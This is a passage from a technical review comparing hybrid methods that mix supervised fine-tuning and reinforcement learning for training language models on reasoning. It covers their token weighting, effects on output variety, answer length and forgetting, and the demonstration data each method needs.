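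A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They picked 256 training problems that a separate reinforcement learning run had struggled with, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them with each method. After SFT, the model solved 85% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 14% after reinforcement learning. Some of this gap reflects memorization, since the SFT model had seen a solution to every problem, and choosing problems that reinforcement learning had struggled with also biases the comparison against it. Prefix-RFT beat reinforcement learning on this set but stayed below SFT. A hybrid that restrains imitation to protect the model seems to also learn less from the demonstrations it most needs.

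PrefixRL's lead over its baselines on AIME 2025 grows with the number of attempts, reaching 18 points at $k=8$ and 28 at $k=64$. That gap is far too large to come from a couple of problems, and blind guessing contributes little at 64 attempts. But 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem that the starting model never solves from one it solves once in a thousand attempts. In the main experiments, the starting model had written the stored solutions to the training problems itself, so none of those problems was strictly beyond it. PrefixRL trained the model to regularly solve problems that had previously taken it more than 512 attempts, which is as useful in practice as a new ability.

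### Loss of variety

Pass@k depends on a model's attempts differing, so researchers also watch entropy. SFT can raise or lower it. Zhang and colleagues found that entropy rose sharply when they mixed unweighted DeepSeek-R1 demonstrations into reinforcement learning, and Lv and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher with HPT than with GRPO throughout training. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, SFT cut entropy sharply, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it to about 0.01. That is roughly the entropy of a model that has two options at every token and picks the second once in 770 times. Pass@64 began to fall about 100 steps into that reinforcement learning.

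The difference most likely comes from who wrote the demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1's text is unfamiliar to the model being trained, so learning it spreads out the model's predictions at first. The demonstrations in *Reuse your FLOPs* were the model's own, one for each of 1,000 problems, and training a model on text to which it already assigns high probability concentrates its predictions further. Zhang and colleagues also found that variety eventually fell after long training on a limited set of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so unfamiliar text protects variety only temporarily.

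Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, recovers only a little of the lost pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a model trained by reinforcement learning until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A uniform penalty on drift left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This fits Zhou's argument that the protection has to target particular problems, because a uniform penalty slows progress on easy problems and still protects rare solutions too little.

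### Copied length and style

A model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 also picks up its habit of writing at length, and every extra token costs time and money whenever anyone uses the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the average answer in tokens:

| Source of the answers | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations | 6,132 | 315 |
| Original model | 659 | 147 |
| Light SFT | 9,966 | 259 |
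| Thorough SFT | 8,442 | 527 |
| Light SFT, then RL | 1,322 | 119 |
| Thorough SFT, then RL | 4,830 | 489 |
| RL alone | 1,423 | 118 |
| CHORD-μ | 6,081 | 197 |
| CHORD-φ | 2,444 | 120 |

On tool use, the model trained with thorough SFT and then reinforcement learning wrote four times as much as the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, but scored a point lower. Reinforcement learning had shortened the original model's answers on this task, which suggests that it would also have removed the habit of writing long answers copied during SFT if SFT had not ingrained it so firmly.

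Some of the extra length helps in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone doubled the length of the original model's solutions. Most of the models that wrote even longer solutions scored higher on the competition problems, though the one after light SFT did not. But CHORD-φ matched or beat CHORD-μ on two of the three mathematics benchmarks while using 40% as many tokens, so a lot of what CHORD-μ copied was style.

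### Forgetting outside the training subject

On the shared test bed, models that imitated heavily did badly on subjects other than mathematics. These are the scores that Huang and colleagues list for the three general benchmarks:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 82.3 | 40.4 | 49.3 |
| SFT | 75.2 | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 72.4 | 24.2 | 37.7 |
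| Plain sum of the losses | 71.2 | 23.7 | 43.2 |
| ReLIFT | 76.2 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| LUFFY | 80.5 | 39.9 | 53.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 84.0 | 39.1 | 52.1 |

GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so chance is 25%, and the SFT model and both combinations that use the full SFT loss score no better than that. The bugs explain part of this, but even corrected SFT scores at chance until reinforcement learning follows. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which can't have taught the model graduate-level science. The knowledge must have survived SFT, but the model had lost the ability to turn it into a usable answer.

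Training can also lower a model's scores on the subject being trained. After light SFT on 500 tool-use demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues' model fell from 50.9 to 30.8 on the half of the test drawn from real users' requests, while its score on the other half hardly changed. Reinforcement learning then raised the score on real users' requests to 68.2. Every method they tried, including SFT alone, raised the model's MMLU-Pro score above the original 24.7, so heavy imitation doesn't always harm general performance.

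Studies of forgetting mostly favour reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that it causes less forgetting than SFT while achieving similar or better results on the target task, and attributed this to training on text the model generates itself. Two studies from 2026 fit that explanation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* links the damage from SFT to training on solutions from a different family of models, and *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* links it to training on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions.

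If unfamiliar text is the main cause of forgetting, hybrids that give improbable tokens little weight should forget less, and the results for LUFFY and CHORD-φ are consistent with this. HPT is harder to explain this way, because it imitates at full weight and still scores above reinforcement learning alone on general benchmarks. However, it imitates only on problems where every rollout fails and continues reinforcement learning on the rest throughout training, which may reverse the forgetting as it occurs. Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting of a different kind, on the rarely solved problems that Zhou describes, and a benchmark that allows one attempt per question would hardly detect it.

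## How the methods differ in weighting and in the data they need

The weight of each token partly determines how much a model learns from a demonstration and how much it forgets. The table gives these weights for the three tokens in the first section's example, which have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.95 under the model. It covers a problem on which every rollout fails and one on which three rollouts succeed. All values are for the first update on a batch.

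| Method | All fail: 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Three succeed: 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CHORD-μ, μ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CHORD-φ, μ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| LUFFY | 0.072 | 0.12 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| HPT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix-RFT, continuation correct | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
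| Prefix-RFT, continuation wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| PrefixRL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Prefix-RFT rows are for a case where all three tokens fall inside the prefix and the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens at the surprising token's position. The entropy filter then keeps the surprising token and probably drops the other two. The tokens it keeps have an average entropy of 3.19, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

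### What sets the weight

Lv and colleagues write the gradients of all these methods in one form, which makes the differences easier to see. As a token weight, it is

$$w_t = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \hat{A}$$

The first factor is 0 for tokens that the trainer leaves out and 1 for the rest. The second is the model's probability for the token divided by a reference probability, and the third is the advantage. In SFT, the reference probability comes from the current model and the advantage is 1, so every included token has a weight of 1.

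The methods change different factors. CHORD-μ replaces the advantage with μ, which follows a schedule. HPT sets the advantage to 1 or 0 according to the success rate. LUFFY calculates the advantage from the rewards of the whole group, and also changes the reference so that the weight depends on the token's probability. Prefix-RFT uses the first factor to keep only uncertain tokens, and PrefixRL uses it to remove the whole prefix.

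As a result, if one lucky rollout succeeds on a problem where every rollout used to fail, HPT's weight drops from 1 to 0 and LUFFY's drops by a seventh. CHORD's doesn't change, because its demonstrations belong to other problems.

On a problem that the model always fails, HPT gives the surprising token about a thousand times as much weight as CHORD-φ does. Both methods beat reinforcement learning alone in the papers that introduced them, so this weight is a poor predictor of how well a method works.

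Updates can be large even when the demonstration has zero weight. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, PrefixRL had larger and less noisy gradients than plain reinforcement learning, because its prefixes led to more successes and it generated fewer tokens. The same paper tested reinforcement learning directly on the stored solutions, with clipped importance ratios. That method's gradients were noisy and spiked at one point, even though some token weights were as low as 0.001.

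However, an untrained prefix can do harm. Huang and colleagues tested a variant in which all eight rollouts continued from the same prefix and the loss ignored the prefix, as in PrefixRL. It averaged 33.8 on mathematics, 11.7 points below reinforcement learning alone. They suggest the model did worse because it was trained with a prefix and tested without one. This result counts against the explanation that PrefixRL works because the whole group shares a prefix. But PrefixRL also keeps the original problems in its training set, and this or other differences between the two experiments could explain the different results.

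### Learning rates and averaging

The weights in the table are comparable only within a single training run. Most trainers use an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so changing every weight in an SFT run from 1 to 0.1 would barely change the updates. The weight of demonstration tokens relative to rollout tokens does matter, as does the learning rate, which sets the step size.

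Learning rates differ a lot between methods. Yan and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for LUFFY, a 50-fold difference. Huang and colleagues used the same two rates for SFT and Prefix-RFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT reached a loss of 0.35 on the demonstrations, and Prefix-RFT reached 0.45. When they ran SFT at the lower rate, its loss was about 0.42, so most of the gap came from the learning rate.

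They also tried the higher rate for reinforcement learning, and the model collapsed. This suggests a practical disadvantage of training on both signals at once. A developer who trains in stages can use a high rate for the demonstrations and a low one for the rollouts, whereas a hybrid with a single rate needs one low enough to keep training on the rollouts stable. ReLIFT avoids this constraint by setting a separate rate for its SFT steps, though that rate is low.

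Averaging also changes the balance between demonstration and rollout tokens. CHORD divides the SFT loss by the number of demonstration tokens in the batch and the GRPO loss by the number of rollout tokens. In the mathematics experiments, a batch has 64 demonstrations of about 6,100 tokens each and 256 rollouts, which initially have about 660 tokens each. With μ = 0.1, the SFT loss has a weight of 0.1 and the GRPO loss has a weight of 0.9. After averaging, a rollout token counts about 21 times as much as a demonstration token, before multiplying by the advantage or CHORD-φ's token weight. If the rollouts grow to 2,400 tokens, this factor falls to about six with the same μ.

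LUFFY sums over all tokens without dividing by each solution's length, so its demonstration and rollout tokens count equally apart from the weights in the table. Copying a coefficient from one codebase to another can therefore change the method without anyone noticing. One of the faults Limozin and colleagues found in SFT software was of this kind.

### What the methods assume about demonstrations

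All these methods except SFT need a reward for the model's own rollouts. They differ more in what they need from the demonstrations:

| Method | Which problems need a demonstration | How much of it the trainer uses | Effect of a wrong demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | No particular ones | All | The model learns to copy it |
| CHORD | No particular ones | All | The model learns to copy it, with a smaller weight |
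| LUFFY | Every training problem | All, including the answer | None if all rollouts fail; otherwise it becomes less likely |
| HPT | Every problem the model might fail | All | The model learns to copy it at full weight |
| Prefix-RFT | Every problem that gets a prefix | The first 5–95% | Depends on whether the continuation succeeds |
| PrefixRL | Every hard problem that gets a prefix | The first 40–80% | The model reads it but isn't trained to copy it |

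The last column follows from the update rules, and for LUFFY it assumes that the verifier also scores the demonstration.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that put whole demonstrations in the group and methods that cut them into prefixes or hints. The second kind could use unfinished solutions, which LUFFY can't score because they have no final answer. A prefix method needs only a useful beginning. Prefix-RFT would need a different schedule for such data, because its first prefixes contain 95% of the solution.

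LUFFY and SRFT need a demonstration for every training problem, which can take a lot of work to produce. To compare them with CHORD on tool use, Zhang and colleagues had to generate a DeepSeek-R1 solution for each of the 5,000 training problems, while CHORD used only 500 demonstrations. CHORD-φ scored 78.5, reinforcement learning alone 77.1, LUFFY 76.1 and SRFT 73.6. The extra demonstrations didn't help, perhaps because the model was instruction-tuned and its style differed greatly from DeepSeek-R1's.

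### How many demonstrations, and from whom

Huang and colleagues varied both the number and the source of the demonstrations for Prefix-RFT, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Demonstrations | Six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 45,000 by DeepSeek-R1 | 41.1 |
| 4,500 by DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8 |
| 450 by DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6 |
| By a distilled model with 32 billion parameters | 40.6 |
| By a distilled model with 7 billion parameters | 40.7 |
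| By a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters | 39.8 |
| None (RL alone) | 30.0 |

With 1% of the demonstrations, Prefix-RFT kept about two-thirds of its lead over reinforcement learning alone. The losses were largest on hard problems. On AIME 2025, it scored over 17 with the full set of demonstrations, 11.8 with 450 demonstrations, and 12.6 with demonstrations from the smallest teacher.

The paper describes the reduction both as fewer demonstrations and as a smaller training set, so it isn't clear whether the other problems stayed in training without a demonstration. The baseline may also be low, because Lv and colleagues measured 34.0 for reinforcement learning alone on the same model. Against that score, the 450-demonstration run would lead by 3.6 points instead of 7.6.

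The smallest teacher is the same size as the student, but it isn't weak. DeepSeek made these distilled models by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they pass on much of R1's way of reasoning. The experiment shows that Prefix-RFT doesn't need a very large teacher, but it gives little evidence about how well the method works with a weak one.

LUFFY also seems to gain little from adding data beyond 20,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 problems, and the model scored 52.8 on AMC, 16.6 on AIME 2024 and 14.3 on AIME 2025. They list scores of 50.9, 17.7 and 14.8 for the original LUFFY run, which used 45,000 problems. The two setups may differ in other ways, but there is no sign of a large benefit from the extra data.

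All these experiments use at most one demonstration per problem. Yan and colleagues call this a limitation of LUFFY. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several demonstrations and using the advantage to determine which ones to reinforce, but leave this for future work.

### A closer style or a stronger teacher

Zhang and colleagues' tool-use test of a weaker teacher with a more familiar style, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also covered CHORD. The student was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

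| Method | DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations | Qwen2.5-72B's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough SFT, then RL | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| CHORD-μ | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| CHORD-φ | 78.5 | 78.3 |

The methods that imitate more heavily gained from the teacher with the closer style, while CHORD-φ scored about the same with either teacher. This is what its token weight is meant to achieve, but the differences are small. CHORD-μ's whole gain came from the half of the test that doesn't use real users' requests, and its score on real requests fell from 69.4 to 68.8.

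The paper's sample answers show the difference in style. When a user asks the system to store one fact about dust storms on Mars, DeepSeek-R1 writes two paragraphs of deliberation before calling the obvious function. The Qwen model writes only three sentences for a different request. In them, it decides to use the current date as both the start and the end of a search, but then enters two different dates. A training set can evidently include a demonstration with an error like this and still be useful.

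A weak student can have trouble learning by imitation. As described earlier, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. SFT also lowered the tool-use score of Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, a small model from another family, from 49.5 to 29.6. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised that score to 52.1, but reinforcement learning alone reached 58.9 and CHORD-φ reached 61.6.

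Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more and better demonstrations might help a weak model get past this stage and make heavier imitation worthwhile. Ding and colleagues' results on Llama-3.2-3B support this, since SFT on a very large set of demonstrations worked far better than any hybrid. However, Ding and colleagues trained a base model on mathematics, so the two studies differ in more than the number of demonstrations.

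PrefixRL doesn't need a teacher, because it can use the model's own rare successes. Qwen's solutions worked about as well for the Llama model as Llama's own. This fits the method's design, since the model only has to use the solutions without learning to write them.

### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

A demonstration may have a wrong answer, or a right answer with faulty reasoning. If a verifier is available, it is easy to remove demonstrations with wrong answers before training, and the shared test bed does this. Some with faulty reasoning can remain, because the verifier checks only the answer.

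HPT looks especially vulnerable to wrong demonstrations. It gives demonstrations full weight on problems where every rollout fails, and these tend to be hard problems, where a teacher is also more likely to make mistakes. LUFFY has some protection if the verifier scores the demonstration, because training then never increases the probability of a wrong one.

In Prefix-RFT, a wrong step in the prefix should usually lower the success rate of the continuations, so training reinforces the prefix less or makes it less likely. But if the model corrects the mistake, it receives the full reward, and training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. The rollback in MOER, Zhong and colleagues' method, wouldn't help either, because it relies on the full demonstration being correct.

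Some evidence suggests that a useless prefix does little harm when the model isn't trained on it. When *Reuse your FLOPs* placed an unrelated problem and its solution before the real problem, PrefixRL performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. A subtly wrong solution to the same problem could still do more harm than an irrelevant one, because the model may follow it.

*ExpRL* (2026) illustrates this risk even though the model being trained never imitates the demonstrations. Instead, a language model judge uses them as reference solutions when scoring rollouts. The judge was worse at telling correct rollouts from incorrect ones without a reference, and its scores often became unreliable when the reference was wrong.

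### Rewards without a verifier

Most of the experiments concern problems with answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues also tried CHORD on RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions that call for an explanation. The reward came from a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps, with demonstrations from a public set of medical reasoning:

| Training | Test score | Answer length in tokens |
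|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 402 |
| RL alone | 76.8 | 685 |
| CHORD-μ | 80.6 | 1,395 |
| CHORD-φ | 81.3 | 1,128 |

Both versions beat reinforcement learning alone by about four points. Their answers were also much longer. They were more than twice the length of the demonstrations, which averaged 550 tokens, so copying the demonstrations can't directly explain the length. Judge models often score longer answers higher, so some of the gain may come from length rather than better medical advice. The comparison doesn't include SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

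The test shows that a hybrid can work without an exact verifier, but it still needs some source of reward. Errors in that reward would affect the methods differently. In CHORD, the demonstration's weight doesn't depend on the reward unless the developer ties μ to it. In LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, the reward sets the weight, and in Prefix-RFT an incorrect reward can reverse the weight's sign. Huang and colleagues list noisy rewards and open-ended writing as future work.

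The judge may not have to be larger than the model it scores. In *ExpRL*, a 4-billion-parameter judge gave useful rewards to an 8-billion-parameter model, as long as the judge had the right reference solution. The paper recommends using a strong reward from the task itself where one exists, as in programming.

### Agent tasks

An agent works in several steps, for example by calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) points out that researchers have studied LUFFY, ReLIFT and similar methods mainly on problems with a single answer, and that their value for longer tool use is underexplored. CHORD's experiments include tool use, but only for a single turn.

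The results for staged training suggest that demonstrations matter more when a task has many steps. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained tool-using agents by reinforcement learning with no SFT stage. Qwen3-4B improved from 33.5 to 41.4 on multi-turn function calling. On τ²-Bench, a test of conversations with users, Qwen3-4B fell from 25.3 to 24.8 and Qwen3-8B fell from 32.3 to 29.1. Reinforcement learning after SFT gave larger and more stable gains. In Zhang and colleagues' single-turn experiment, by contrast, skipping SFT did not hurt performance.

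Demonstration quality mattered even in a very small set. *EnvFactory* compared 250 demonstrations with and without a refinement step, and the refined ones gave consistently better results, most clearly on requests where a necessary function or piece of information was missing.

Agent tasks also have many valid routes to the same result, and *PACT* (2026) warns that SFT can tie a model too closely to one of them. PACT combines features of CHORD and POPE by using each expert trace both as text to imitate and as extra context for reinforcement learning. Its SFT loss covers only the tokens that the expert model wrote, so the agent doesn't learn to imitate tool outputs.

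Records of agent work may also lack the reasoning behind each step. For example, a log may show only what somebody clicked. None of the methods in the table of weights was designed for such data. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses actions alone as guidance, instead of full traces of reasoning and action, and is meant to intervene as little as each task allows.

### Which data favours which method

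These experiments used different models and tasks, so the following recommendations are inferences and not tested results.

When a stronger model has produced tens of thousands of correct solutions, SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the best starting point. Imitation takes little compute compared with generating rollouts, and the corrected scores support this order.

With only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations and a model that already has a settled style, CHORD-φ looks safer because it limits the damage from unfamiliar text. It also works when the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning problems don't match. If they do match and a verifier is available, Prefix-RFT is an alternative, though its published results have been hard to reproduce.

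If the model solves a problem only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, PrefixRL can use those rare successes without a teacher. If the model never solves it, the solutions have to come from elsewhere. When these are short human solutions that skip steps, POPE's approach of letting the model read them seems better than training it to imitate them.

Methods that copy demonstrations at full weight, such as HPT, are the riskiest choice when many demonstrations may be wrong and nobody can check them. A developer with no usable reward can only use SFT, so the quality of the demonstrations matters most. For long agent tasks, training on a small, carefully refined set of demonstrations before reinforcement learning has the most direct support, although that support comes from a single paper.
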